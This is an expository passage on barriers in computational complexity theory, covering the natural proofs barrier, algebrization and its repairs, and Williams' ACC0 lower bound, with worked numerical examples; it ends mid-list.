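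Razborov and Rudich found natural properties in every lower bound they examined for circuits that may use NOT gates. Strong lower bounds also exist for circuits without NOT gates, but the definition of a natural property does not fit them, because nobody had a workable notion of a random function computable without NOT gates.

### Pseudorandom functions

A natural property useful against P/poly would be a statistical test that accepts many random functions and rejects every function with small circuits. Cryptographers try to build functions for which no such test exists.

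Razborov and Rudich start from a *pseudorandom generator* G, an efficient algorithm that stretches a random seed of k bits into 2k bits. A circuit breaks G if it accepts G's outputs noticeably more or less often than it accepts truly random strings. The *hardness* of G is the smallest S for which a circuit with at most S gates can break G with a difference in acceptance probability of at least 1/S. The barrier assumes that some generator in P/poly has hardness at least 2^(k^ε), for a constant ε > 0. Razborov and Rudich mention a generator based on discrete logarithms for which researchers believed that ε could be about 1/3.

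Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn a generator into a *pseudorandom function*. Their construction uses a binary tree of depth n with the seed x written at its root. At each node above the leaves, it applies G to the string written there, then writes the first k bits of the output at the left child and the last k bits at the right child. An n-bit input y describes a path from the root, where 0 means left and 1 means right. The value f_x(y) is the first bit at the leaf where the path ends.

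For n = 20, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, but computing one value takes only 20 applications of G because we can ignore everything off the path. So if k is polynomial in n, each function f_x has polynomial-size circuits, but its truth table should look random to anyone who does not know x.

### The theorem and its proof

Razborov and Rudich proved that if a generator in P/poly has hardness at least 2^(k^ε), no natural property is useful against P/poly. They suppose that some natural property C is useful against P/poly, assume that C itself is constructive and large, and derive a contradiction in five steps.

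1. Choose seeds of about n^(2/ε) bits, so that k^ε is about n². Breaking G then takes circuits of size about 2^(n²), while testing for C takes only 2^(O(n)) steps. (With ε = 1/3 the seed has n⁶ bits, which is shorter than the truth table only from n = 30 on.)
2. Every function f_x has polynomial-size circuits. Since C is useful, none of these functions has the property once n is large enough.
3. Since C is large, a random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−O(n)). The test for C therefore distinguishes random functions from pseudorandom ones.
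4. Change one into the other gradually. Begin with independent random strings at all the leaves, which gives a random function. Then go through the 2ⁿ − 1 internal nodes from the bottom up. At each node, replace the two independent strings at its children with the two halves of G applied to a fresh random string at the node. After the last replacement, at the root, the function is f_x for a random x. The probability of passing the test has dropped to zero by then, so some single replacement changed it by at least 2^(−O(n)).
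5. The functions before and after that replacement differ only in whether one pair of strings is random or comes from G. To test an unknown string of 2k bits, put its halves in that position, fix the other random strings in the best way, compute the truth table and run the test for C. This takes a circuit of size 2^(O(n)) and succeeds with advantage 2^(−O(n)), which contradicts the hardness of G.

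As an example of step 4, suppose that half of all functions of 20 variables have the property. The tree has 1,048,575 internal nodes, so at least one replacement changes the probability of passing by at least 1 in 2.1 million. This difference is tiny, but a generator with exponential hardness must rule out even smaller ones.

The proof also works under weaker conditions. Chow gives a version in which the property may be as rare as 2^(−n^d), for any constant d. The test may also use circuits of quasi-polynomial size in N, meaning that the exponent of N can grow like a fixed power of log N. Lower-bound proofs at the time met much stricter conditions. For every one they knew of, Razborov and Rudich could find a polynomial-time property that almost all functions have.

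### The assumption behind the barrier

Unlike the relativization barrier, the natural proofs barrier depends on an unproved assumption, that some efficient pseudorandom generator is hard to break. If this is false, the barrier disappears. The assumption implies P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could tell a generator's outputs from random strings by checking whether some seed produces a given string. That check is an NP problem, since the seed is a short certificate.

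The barrier relies on a stronger form of the hardness that researchers are trying to prove. Strong cryptography requires more than P ≠ NP. Some easily computed functions must also look random to every fast test, including the one a natural proof needs. Razborov and Rudich called natural proofs almost "self-defeating" for this reason.

A circuit is a short certificate that a function has small circuits, and checking it against the truth table takes time polynomial in N. If P = NP, we could therefore test in polynomial time whether a function has small circuits, and having none would be a natural property. Williams (2012) notes in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* that an unconditional proof of the barrier, showing that no natural property is useful against P/poly, would also prove that P ≠ NP.

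A natural proof of P ≠ NP remains possible if P differs from NP but strong pseudorandom generators do not exist. Few researchers expect this, since it would undermine much of cryptography.

Some versions of the barrier need no assumption. One concerns the discrete logarithm problem, recovering the exponent a from gᵃ modulo a prime. If this problem is hard for some inputs, it is also hard for typical ones. Avi Wigderson pointed out that a natural proof could therefore never show that the problem needs exponential-size circuits, whether or not it does. If the proof were correct, a standard construction would turn the problem into a strong pseudorandom generator, which the proof's natural property would break.

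Razborov and Rudich also showed unconditionally that a property testable in AC⁰ cannot be useful against constant-depth circuits with parity gates. Their proof uses pseudorandom functions that Noam Nisan had built for this case. A constant-depth circuit can test robustness, but Smolensky's property requires computing the rank of a matrix. This helps explain why results like his needed new methods.

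The conditional barrier probably also applies to circuits far weaker than P/poly. *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (2013) states that if certain number-theoretic problems are exponentially hard on average, pseudorandom functions exist even in TC⁰, which consists of constant-depth circuits with gates that take a majority vote. No widely believed conjecture implies that pseudorandom functions exist in ACC⁰, where the gates can instead count modulo a fixed number. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) describes an analogous barrier for circuits that compute polynomials, but there is not yet comparable evidence for it.

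### Whether the results of 2026 weaken the assumption

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains the new algorithms, which take time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^a for any a < 1, such as n^0.99.

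The natural proofs barrier needs a much weaker kind of hardness, with an exponent of k^ε for some ε > 0. Suppose a generator with a k-bit seed has k^c gates. Deciding whether it can produce a given string is then a 3-SAT problem with about k^c variables. If c is greater than 1, the new algorithms are slower on this problem than trying all 2^k seeds. If c = 1, they are faster, but the exponent in their running time is still larger than k^ε for every ε below 1. The refutation therefore does not contradict the assumption.

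If 3-SAT could be solved in time 2^(n^δ) for every δ > 0, the same reduction would break every generator too quickly for the assumption to hold. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that satisfiability is far harder than this. They propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis that rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−δ)) for every δ > 0.

Attacks on particular cryptographic systems do not show that the barrier fails either, because it needs only one strong generator. No attack published in 2026 breaks all the candidates. Quantum attacks are even less relevant. A natural property would give an ordinary circuit that breaks the generator, and Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for calculating discrete logarithms efficiently on a quantum computer does not provide one.

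### Giving up constructivity

A lower bound requires usefulness, so a proof can avoid the barrier only by giving up constructivity or largeness. Without constructivity, a large and useful property is easy to find, because having no small circuits is one. The difficulty is showing that a particular function in NP has this property. Steven Rudich showed that, under a stronger assumption about pseudorandomness, the barrier still applies if constructivity is weakened to require only that yes answers have certificates that are easy to check. His result does not cover the property of having no small circuits, because the obvious certificates are small circuits, and these show that a function lacks the property.

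Williams found a more basic problem with this approach. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which certificates and the time to check them may be exponentially long. He proved that NEXP has problems outside P/poly if and only if some polynomial-time algorithm, for infinitely many truth-table lengths, accepts at least one function and rejects every function with small circuits. The same equivalence holds for several smaller circuit classes. Any proof of such a lower bound therefore implies that a constructive, useful property exists, even if that property doesn't appear in the proof.

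The point is easier to see for NP. If SAT, the problem of satisfying a Boolean formula, requires circuits of superpolynomial size at infinitely many input lengths, the property "is the truth table of SAT" separates NP from P/poly. (If SAT is hard at all large input lengths, the property is also useful in the stricter sense defined above.) We can test for it in time polynomial in N by trying every assignment for every formula. But the property is far from large, because it holds for only one function at each input length. The condition to give up is therefore largeness, not constructivity.

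### Giving up largeness

A proof without largeness would use some special feature of SAT that few other functions have. Many standard methods cannot do this. Razborov and Rudich considered ways of assigning a number μ(f) to each Boolean function such that

- μ is at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and
- μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) are both at most μ(f) + μ(g).

For any formal complexity measure μ, μ(f) is a lower bound on the size of a Boolean formula for f. "Natural Proofs" shows that if μ(f) = t for even one function f, then μ is at least t/4 for at least a quarter of all Boolean functions on the same number of variables.

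The proof splits f using a random function b. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, we have

f = (b AND (NOT b ⊕ f)) OR (NOT b AND (b ⊕ f)).

The first half equals f where b is 1, and the second half equals f where b is 0. Each of the four functions b, NOT (b ⊕ f), NOT b and b ⊕ f is uniformly random on its own. If more than three quarters of all functions had μ below t/4, some choice of b would put all four below t/4. Then μ(f) would be less than t, a contradiction. Using such a measure to prove that SAT is hard therefore also proves that many random functions are hard.

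Chow found that a proof would have to give up surprisingly little largeness. To define his property, *discrimination*, let n = 2^m, so that each n-bit input is itself the truth table of a function of m variables. A function of n variables is discriminating if it outputs 1 on at least a fraction 1/n of its inputs, and 0 on every truth table of a function computable with at most m^e gates, where e is a suitable constant.

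If a discriminating function had polynomial-size circuits, the truth tables on which it outputs 1 would form a large property that small circuits can test and that no function with few gates has. Strong generators rule out natural properties of this kind. Under the usual assumption that such generators exist, every discriminating function therefore lies outside P/poly. This means that being a discriminating function is itself a useful property, which follows from the failure of natural proofs.

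One discriminating function outputs 0 exactly when its input is the truth table of a function with small circuits. A small circuit is a short certificate for a 0 output, so recognizing these inputs is an NP problem. If strong pseudorandom generators exist, no discriminating function is in P/poly, so discrimination separates NP from P/poly. We can test whether a function f is discriminating in time nearly linear in the length of f's truth table.

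With m = 20 and a limit of 8,000 gates, f has 1,048,576 input bits. The definition forces f to output 0 on fewer than 2^115,384 of its 2^1,048,576 inputs and leaves it almost unrestricted on the rest, so nearly all of its truth table can be random. But each forced 0 halves the number of functions that qualify, so the property is rare, with a density of about 2^(−q(n)), where q grows slightly faster than any polynomial. The barrier covers densities of 2^(−n^d) for every constant d, so discrimination falls just outside it.

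Salil Vadhan then found a simpler example, which assumes only that SAT needs circuits of size 2^(n^ε). It consists of functions that correctly solve the SAT instance encoded in their first k input bits when all the other bits are 0, and that can take any value on other inputs. If k is slightly more than (log n)^(1/ε), these functions have no polynomial-size circuits, although their truth tables are almost entirely unrestricted.

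Neither example proves that P ≠ NP, because each assumes a form of hardness that already implies it. But they show that a little structure in an otherwise random function can be enough to get around the barrier. Chow suggested looking for measures that almost satisfy Razborov and Rudich's two rules, but had no candidate.

### Other arguments outside the barrier

The theorem also leaves some indirect arguments open. Garlík and colleagues point out that a natural proof might establish a statement from which an unnatural argument then derives a strong lower bound. The barrier can also be hard to apply to a given proof, because it rules out certain properties and it can be hard to tell which property the proof uses.

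Diagonalization avoids largeness more directly, because an argument about one specially built problem need not apply to a random function. Razborov and Rudich noted that their results are not evidence for or against its prospects. On its own, diagonalization usually runs into the relativization barrier instead. But in 2011, Williams combined it with circuit facts that no longer hold when an oracle is added, and proved that NEXP is not contained in ACC⁰.

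Progress has been much slower for general circuits. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody has proved even a superlinear lower bound on circuit size for any problem in NP. The natural proofs barrier does not fully explain this, because it concerns superpolynomial bounds, and a bound of n² is far weaker.

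## Algebrization: why turning logic into polynomials is not enough

In December 1989, four researchers announced a theorem about interactive proofs that is false relative to a published oracle. Their method, *arithmetization*, replaces Boolean formulas with polynomials. *Algebrization* is a barrier that prevents proofs relying on this method alone from settling P versus NP.

### The oracle that put coNP out of reach

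An interactive proof extends the idea of a certificate by letting the verifier flip coins, question the prover and accept a limited risk of error. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, give the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that joined points differ. A prover can show that such a colouring exists by presenting one, but it is much less clear what a prover could send to show that none exists. Deciding whether no colouring exists is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

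Theorists generally believed that IP was not much larger than NP. This belief seemed to gain support in 1986, when Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof. Fortnow recalls that they then conjectured the same was true without an oracle.

Such an oracle only has to hide one string. Consider the problem of deciding, given n zeros, whether the oracle A contains *no* string of length n. Suppose that it contains none, and that a prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3. The verifier has time to ask about only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ strings, so there is at least one string that it almost never asks about. Add that string to A. The correct answer is now no, but a prover who follows the same strategy as before still succeeds almost as often, well above the permitted 1/3. Repeating this for every verifier,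 at longer and longer lengths, gives an oracle on which they all fail. (A random oracle also keeps coNP out of IP, as Goldreich (2003) notes.)

### The sum-check protocol

Arithmetization follows simple rules:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- x AND y becomes xy.
- x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy.

The polynomial agrees with the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but it also has values at other points. These extra values help the verifier because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree on at most d points. If a prover sends the wrong polynomial, the verifier can probably detect the error by checking a random point.

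Take the formula (x OR y) AND (NOT y OR z). The rules give

P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the sum of P over all eight is 4. The *sum-check protocol* lets a prover convince a verifier of this total without the verifier adding up the terms. All arithmetic is modulo 13, a prime larger than any possible total. In this example, the verifier randomly chooses 3, 4 and 6.

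1. The prover sends g₁(x) = 2x + 1, which should be the sum of P(x, y, z) over the four choices of y and z. The verifier confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 3 = 4. It then picks x = 3 and computes g₁(3) = 7.
2. The prover must now show that the sum of P(3, y, z) over y and z is 7, and sends g₂(y) = 2y² + 6y + 6. The verifier confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 6 + 14 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13. It picks y = 4 and computes g₂(4) = 62, which is 10.
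3. The prover sends g₃(z) = 6z + 2, which should equal P(3, 4, z). The verifier confirms that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 2 + 8 = 10, picks z = 6 and computes g₃(6) = 38, which is 12.
4. The verifier works out P(3, 4, 6) from the formula. The result is (−5)(21) = −105, which is also 12 modulo 13, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 5. The true g₁ would fail the check in step 1, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 3x + 1. This passes because 1 + 4 = 5, but it agrees with 2x + 1 only at x = 0. If the verifier picks x = 3, the prover has to defend a sum of 10 when the true value is 7. The prover escapes only if the verifier picks a point where the false polynomial equals the true one. The polynomials have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so the chance of this happening in at least one round is at most 4/13, which is below 1/3.

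The same protocol can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by proving that the total is 0. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three entries each, the degrees add up to at most 1,200, so with a prime above 2¹⁰⁰ the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 1 in 10²⁷. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof, contrary to what Fortnow and Sipser had conjectured.

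### From counting to IP = PSPACE

The original protocol of Lund and colleagues checked claims about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is calculated by taking every way to choose one entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. The verifier first reduces a claim about an r × r matrix to claims about r smaller matrices, then merges these claims in pairs. To check that matrices C and D have the stated permanents, it asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x and then picks a random value of x. This leaves one matrix to check instead of two.

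For an N × N matrix of zeros and ones, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below N³/p, where p is a prime larger than N!. For N = 10 this is less than 1 in 3,600. Leslie Valiant had shown that computing permanents is as hard as counting satisfying assignments. Seinosuke Toda had shown that counting them is enough to solve every problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP and coNP to statements with any fixed number of alternating quantifiers. Together these results give interactive proofs for the whole hierarchy.

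Adi Shamir soon extended the method to PSPACE. Deciding whether a formula with quantifiers is true is PSPACE-complete, and quantifiers also have polynomial versions. "For every y, P(x, y)" becomes P(x, 0) · P(x, 1), and "there exists y" becomes the corresponding expression for OR. But each quantifier can double the degree in x. After 100 quantifiers the degree could reach 2¹⁰⁰, and the polynomial would have too many coefficients for the prover to send.

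Shamir used dummy variables to keep the degree low. Alexander Shen instead replaced a polynomial Q(x) with (1 − x)Q(0) + xQ(1). The two agree at 0 and 1, the only values that matter for the truth of the formula, but the new polynomial has degree 1. The verifier checks each replacement in an extra round. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has an interactive proof. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best prover's chance of success by working through all possible conversations, so IP = PSPACE.

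### Where the proof needs more than an oracle

The verifier uses the formula only in the last step, when it evaluates P at a random point, and this step fails with an oracle. Suppose the formula contains a gate A(y, z), which outputs the oracle's answer about the string yz. To evaluate P, the verifier needs the gate's value at a point such as (4, 6), but the oracle only answers questions about strings of zeros and ones.

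Some polynomial does agree with A on those strings. If A contains 01 and 10 but not 00 or 11, for example, one such polynomial is

Ã(x, y) = (1 − x)y + x(1 − y) = x + y − 2xy,

and its value at (4, 6) is −38, or 1 modulo 13. To write this polynomial down, however, the verifier must know whether A contains each of the four strings. For strings of length k there are 2ᵏ such questions, too many for a polynomial-time verifier. It cannot simply ask the prover for the value either, because the prover might lie.

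Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2008), removed the difficulty by giving the verifier a second oracle that evaluates the polynomial. An *extension* Ã of an oracle A consists of a polynomial for each string length and each finite field. Each polynomial agrees with A on zeros and ones, and its degree in every variable stays below a fixed constant. The definition of algebrization then has two parts:

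- An inclusion C ⊆ D *algebrizes* if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every extension Ã.
- A separation C ⊄ D *algebrizes* if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every A and Ã.

With this definition, IP = PSPACE algebrizes. The verifier runs the protocol as before and queries Ã in the last step. This gives PSPACE^A ⊆ IP^Ã, provided that the PSPACE machine makes only queries of polynomial length.

Only one class gets the extension because Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove the theorem when both classes have it. If PSPACE machines could also query Ã, the formula would contain gates for Ã, and the verifier would need an extension of the extension. Extending only one oracle also ensures that every relativizing inclusion or separation algebrizes, since a machine with access to Ã can recover A by querying only zeros and ones.

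### Circuit lower bounds that escape both older barriers

By 2008, researchers had combined arithmetization with diagonalization, so a new barrier was needed. In 1998, for example, Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf used this combination to prove that MA_EXP is not contained in P/poly. MA_EXP is the exponential-time version of MA, the class of problems in which a prover sends one message and a randomized polynomial-time verifier checks it.

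The proof is by contradiction. If MA_EXP had polynomial-size circuits, small circuits could count satisfying assignments. A prover could then send such a circuit as its one message, and the verifier could run the interactive proof using the circuit to compute the prover's answers. MA would therefore contain every problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Scaled up to exponential time, this containment would imply that MA_EXP contains problems that Ravi Kannan had already shown to lack polynomial-size circuits.

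The interactive proof does not relativize, and Kannan's diagonalization does not give a natural property, so neither older barrier applies. But the interactive proof algebrizes and every other step relativizes, so the whole result algebrizes. Aaronson and Wigderson found that similar lower bounds by Vinodchandran and by Rahul Santhanam also algebrize.

### Worlds for P versus NP

To show that no algebrizing proof can establish P ≠ NP, we need an oracle A and an extension Ã for which NP^Ã ⊆ P^A. We can again take A to be the PSPACE-complete oracle from the relativization barrier, and Ã to be its *multilinear* extension, the unique one with degree at most 1 in each variable. The value of Ã at any point is a sum with one term for each string of the relevant length. A machine can add these terms one at a time while reusing the same memory, so evaluating Ã, like evaluating A, takes only polynomial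 memory. Therefore NP^Ã = PSPACE = P^A.

Ruling out a proof that P = NP requires an oracle for which NP^A is not contained in P^Ã. Baker, Gill and Solovay's search problem no longer works automatically, because a multilinear extension can make it trivial. If A is a function on n bits, then

Σ A(x) = 2ⁿ · Ã(1/2, …, 1/2),

where the sum runs over all n-bit strings. In the example above, 1/2 is 7 modulo 13, and Ã(7, 7) = 7. Multiplying by 4 gives 28, or 2, which is the number of strings in A. With a large enough prime, one query therefore reveals whether A contains any string of length n.

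Aaronson and Wigderson avoided this in two ways. One was to allow polynomials of degree 2 in each variable. Suppose an algorithm has queried t points, with t < 2ⁿ, and received 0 each time. A multilinear polynomial is determined by its 2ⁿ values on strings of zeros and ones, and requiring it to be 0 at the t queried points imposes t linear equations on those values. Some multilinear polynomial therefore satisfies these equations and equals 1 on at least 2ⁿ − t strings. Let w be one of these strings, and multiply this polynomial by the multilinear polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string. The product extends an oracle that contains only w, yet it is 0 at every point the algorithm queried. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish this oracle from an empty one until it has made 2ⁿ queries.

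The other method uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each has half the input. Alice gets the part of A for strings beginning with 0, and Bob gets the part for strings beginning with 1. Any value of the multilinear extension is the sum of a part Alice can compute and a part Bob can compute. In the example, at (4, 6) and modulo 13, Alice's part is (1 − 4) · 6 = 8 and Bob's is 4 · (1 − 6) = 6, which add up to 1. They can therefore simulate an algorithm that makes T queries by exchanging about T · n · log |F| bits, where |F| is the size of the field.

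Known lower bounds on communication give lower bounds on queries to Ã. In the Disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each have a string of N bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. They must exchange a number of bits proportional to N, even if they use randomness. If their strings are the two halves of an oracle A, the question becomes whether some x satisfies A(0x) = A(1x) = 1. An NP machine can guess x and check it with two queries. Each half of A has N = 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, so a randomized algorithm with access to Ã needs about 2ⁿ/(n log |F|) queries. For n = 100 and a field of size 2¹⁰⁰, this is 10²⁶ queries, up to a constant factor.

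Communication complexity only gives oracles relative to which classes differ. For an oracle relative to which P equals NP, Aaronson and Wigderson still needed the PSPACE-complete oracle.

### What else the barrier covers

Many other open questions turned out to lie behind the same barrier. Algebrizing techniques cannot prove any of these statements:

- P ≠ PSPACE.
- P = RP, where RP contains the problems with a fast randomized algorithm that can err only when the correct answer is yes.
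- Randomized or quantum computers can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.
- Every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits.
- Ordinary randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time everything that quantum computers can.
- NEXP is not contained in P/poly.
- Some problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size.

Algebrizing techniques give superpolynomial circuit lower bounds for MA_EXP but not for NEXP. For every fixed k, they also give a circuit lower bound of nᵏ for a version of MA, but they cannot give even a superlinear bound for NP. Under standard hardness assumptions MA and NP are equal, so the barrier seems to block results only slightly stronger than those already proved.

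Later work used the communication method for other classes. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) showed that arithmetization alone cannot prove NISZK ⊆ PP. NISZK is a class of problems with non-interactive proofs that reveal almost nothing beyond the answer.

Repeating the extension, by taking the binary digits of Ã as a new oracle, extending that, and so on, does not help prove P ≠ NP, because with a PSPACE-complete oracle every extension in the sequence remains in PSPACE. Using matrices or other non-commutative algebras does not avoid the barrier either, as long as their elements have polynomial size. But Aaronson and Wigderson could not rule out a proof using a double extension for P versus RP or for NEXP versus P/poly.

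The barrier also has little bearing on non-relativizing techniques other than arithmetization. Andy Drucker found an oracle and extension for which the *PCP theorem* fails. By this theorem, every NP problem has certificates that a randomized verifier can check by reading only a constant number of bits. Researchers had proved it in the early 1990s, so known mathematics can prove some results that fail to algebrize.

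### Repairing the definition

Algebrization has a logical flaw that relativization does not. Suppose someone found a class C and gave algebrizing proofs that C ⊆ NEXP and C ⊄ P/poly. Together, these would imply that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which does not algebrize. The definition does not exclude this, because the two proofs refer to different versions of C. The inclusion puts C^A inside NEXP^Ã, while the separation concerns C^Ã. Two algebrizing steps might therefore combine into a proof that the barrier was supposed to rule out. The definition also covers only inclusions and separations, so it does not apply to a conditional statement or to a proof as a whole.

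Impagliazzo and colleagues addressed this by adding an axiom to RCT, the theory that describes relativizing arguments. Their axiom, *Arithmetic Checkability*, states that every problem in NP has a checker that is an efficiently computable low-degree polynomial f. The answer for an input x is yes if and only if f(x, y) ≠ 0 for some binary string y. The axiom holds for real computers and for some arbitrarily powerful oracles, whereas local checkability holds only for very limited ones.

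Anything deduced from consequences of the axioms is itself a consequence of the axioms. The theory proves IP = PSPACE and MA_EXP ⊄ P/poly, but it cannot settle P versus NP or P versus BPP, the class of problems with efficient randomized algorithms. Impagliazzo and colleagues were unable to show that NEXP ⊄ P/poly is unprovable in the theory. The theory also cannot prove the well-known theorem NEXP = MIP unless the NEXP machines are limited to queries of polynomial length.

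Aydınlıoğlu and Bach instead gave every class the same oracle, and required it to be the multilinear extension Ã of some language A over fields of size 2ᵏ. A statement *affinely relativizes* if it holds for every such oracle. Formulas can now contain gates for Ã, and arithmetizing these gates directly seems to require a further extension, which is the problem that Aaronson and Wigderson had avoided. The proof avoids it because each value of Ã is a sum of values of A. It rewrites every gate for Ã as a sum over gates for A and moves these sums to the front of the formula, where the sum-check protocol can handle them. Arithmetizing the remaining gates then requires only Ã.

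The three approaches compare as follows.

| | Closed under deduction | Applies to | P ≠ NP out of reach | NEXP ⊄ P/poly out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Wigderson | Not known | Inclusions and separations | Yes | Yes |
| Impagliazzo and colleagues | Yes | Statements in general | Yes | Left open |
| Aydınlıoğlu and Bach | Yes | Statements in general | Yes | Yes |

Affine relativization repairs the most, but it does not capture everything either. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach split the proof of NEXP ⊆ MIP into two steps. The first turns a NEXP problem into a multi-prover proof in which a false claim has some chance, however small, of being caught. The second raises that chance to a constant. Only the second step affinely relativizes. The first depends on the locality of computation, the property behind Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani's axiom. The PCP theorem also lies outside their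 framework.

### New barriers from Missing-String

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues extended the communication method to circuit lower bounds, which Aaronson and Wigderson could handle only by constructing polynomials directly. The natural starting point was Missing-String, the problem of finding a string absent from a list, but this is easy when Alice and Bob each hold half the list. They can count how many of their strings come before a given string in alphabetical order and use binary search to find a gap.

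Chen and colleagues therefore made the problem harder. In *XOR-Missing-String*, Alice has m strings of length n and Bob has another m, where m < 2^(n/2). They must find a string that is not the bitwise exclusive-or of one of Alice's strings and one of Bob's. There are fewer than 2ⁿ such pairs, so a solution always exists. When m is far below 2^(n/2), a random string is almost certainly a solution, but different guesses give different solutions. A machine that defines one fixed hard function must produce the same solution every time, and doing so requires a lot of communication.

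To get a barrier, Chen and colleagues use an oracle that stores two such lists for each input length i. Each string has length 2ⁱ, so it can serve as the truth table of a function on i bits. If a machine's truth table is the exclusive-or of Alice's jth string and Bob's kth string, a small circuit with j and k built in can compute the same function by looking up one bit of each string in the oracle and taking their exclusive-or. A machine can therefore compute a hard function only if it solves XOR-Missing-String on these lists. The communication lower bounds make it possible to choose lists on which the machines fail.

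These results concern classes with running time 2^(O(n)). One of them, PostBPE, contains the problems solvable by randomized algorithms that may discard unwanted runs, even if almost all runs are unwanted. The promise versions of PostBPE and MA_E, in which an algorithm has to be correct only on specified inputs, each have linear-size circuits at infinitely many input lengths relative to some oracle. An algebrizing proof therefore cannot show that these classes need more than linear-size circuits at every large input length. The known algebrizing proof gives a much stronger bound for MA_E, but only at infinitely many lengths.

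Another oracle gives linear-size circuits at all input lengths for BPE, the class for ordinary randomized algorithms. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar result using extensions of degree 2. The new result uses multilinear extensions, so it also rules out affinely relativizing proofs.

The remaining barrier limits how large a lower bound algebrizing techniques can prove. A function h is *half-exponential* if h(h(n)) is about 2ⁿ. Such a function grows faster than n^(log n) but more slowly than 2^√n. The method in Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf's 1998 proof only gives lower bounds below half-exponential. For any h that grows faster than half-exponential, Chen and colleagues built an oracle for which both the deterministic class E and "robust" MA_E have circuits of size h(n) at every input length. A robust MA_E machine must compute a hard function for every oracle on which it meets the definition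 of MA. The hard problem in the 1998 proof always belongs to one of these two classes, so that proof cannot give much larger lower bounds without a non-algebrizing step.

Nobody knows yet whether the same limit applies to all of MA_E, or whether algebrizing techniques can show that MA itself needs circuits larger than nᵏ for every fixed k. Aaronson and Wigderson thought familiar arithmetization methods might be enough to prove the MA bound, but nobody has found such a proof or a barrier against one.

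## Proofs that get past the barriers

Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that people really want to prove that all the known techniques will fail on a problem, so they should look for new ones. A barrier against one family of techniques does not show this, because a proof can combine techniques. A proof that uses both diagonalization and circuit analysis may avoid the barriers that stop either alone. The best-known example is Ryan Williams' proof, announced in 2010, that NEXP is not contained in ACC⁰.

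### Williams' satisfiability algorithm

ACC⁰ circuits have polynomial size and constant depth, and their gates compute AND, OR or a count modulo a fixed number. They seem far too weak to solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, but before Williams' proof nobody could rule this out, even for circuits made only of gates counting modulo 6. Smolensky's polynomial method doesn't cover that case because it requires the modulus to be a power of a prime.

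Williams started from an algorithm that decides whether some input makes a given ACC⁰ circuit output 1. For a circuit with n inputs, trying every input takes about 2ⁿ steps. His algorithm takes about 2^(n − n^δ), where δ > 0 depends on the circuit's depth and modulus.

1. Choose n^δ of the inputs. For each of their 2^(n^δ) possible settings, make a copy of the circuit with those inputs fixed, and join all the copies with an OR. The new circuit is larger, but it has only n − n^δ inputs and is satisfiable exactly when the old one is.
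2. Rewrite the new circuit in two layers. By a theorem of Andrew Yao, which Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui improved, an ACC⁰ circuit's output depends only on how many gates in a certain collection of small ANDs are true. If δ is small enough, there are fewer than 2^(0.1n) of these ANDs.
3. Count the true ANDs for every input at once. If S is the set of variables equal to 1, an AND of the variables in T is true exactly when T is a subset of S. The algorithm therefore needs, for every S, the number of ANDs whose variables all lie in S. It finds these numbers by going through the variables one at a time and adding the count for each set without that variable to the count for the same set with it.

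With m variables, the last stage takes m · 2^(m−1) additions. For m = 20 that is about 10.5 million additions, whereas checking 1,000 ANDs separately on each of the 1,048,576 inputs would take about a billion steps.

The saving is a factor of roughly 2^(n^δ). This is tiny next to 2ⁿ, but it exceeds every polynomial, which is all that the rest of the proof requires.

### From the algorithm to the lower bound

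The contradiction comes from the time hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic machines. For some problem L, a nondeterministic machine can solve L in about 2ⁿ steps, but no such machine can solve it in 2ⁿ/n. The ordinary diagonal argument does not prove this directly. A nondeterministic machine accepts if any of its guesses succeeds, so another machine cannot give the opposite answer just by reversing the outcome of each guess.

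Stanislav Žák's proof delays the reversal. On every input in a long run except the last, his machine D copies the kth machine's answer on the next, slightly longer input. On the last input, D reverses the kth machine's answer on the first, which is so much shorter that D has time to try every guess. If the two machines agreed throughout, the kth machine would give the same answer on every input in the run, yet its answers on the first and last inputs would differ.

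Now suppose that NEXP is contained in ACC⁰. Williams showed how to solve L too quickly.

1. Cook's theorem turns an input of length n into a 3-SAT formula with about 2ⁿ clauses, up to a polynomial factor. The formula is too long to write down, but a small circuit can produce its ith clause when given i.
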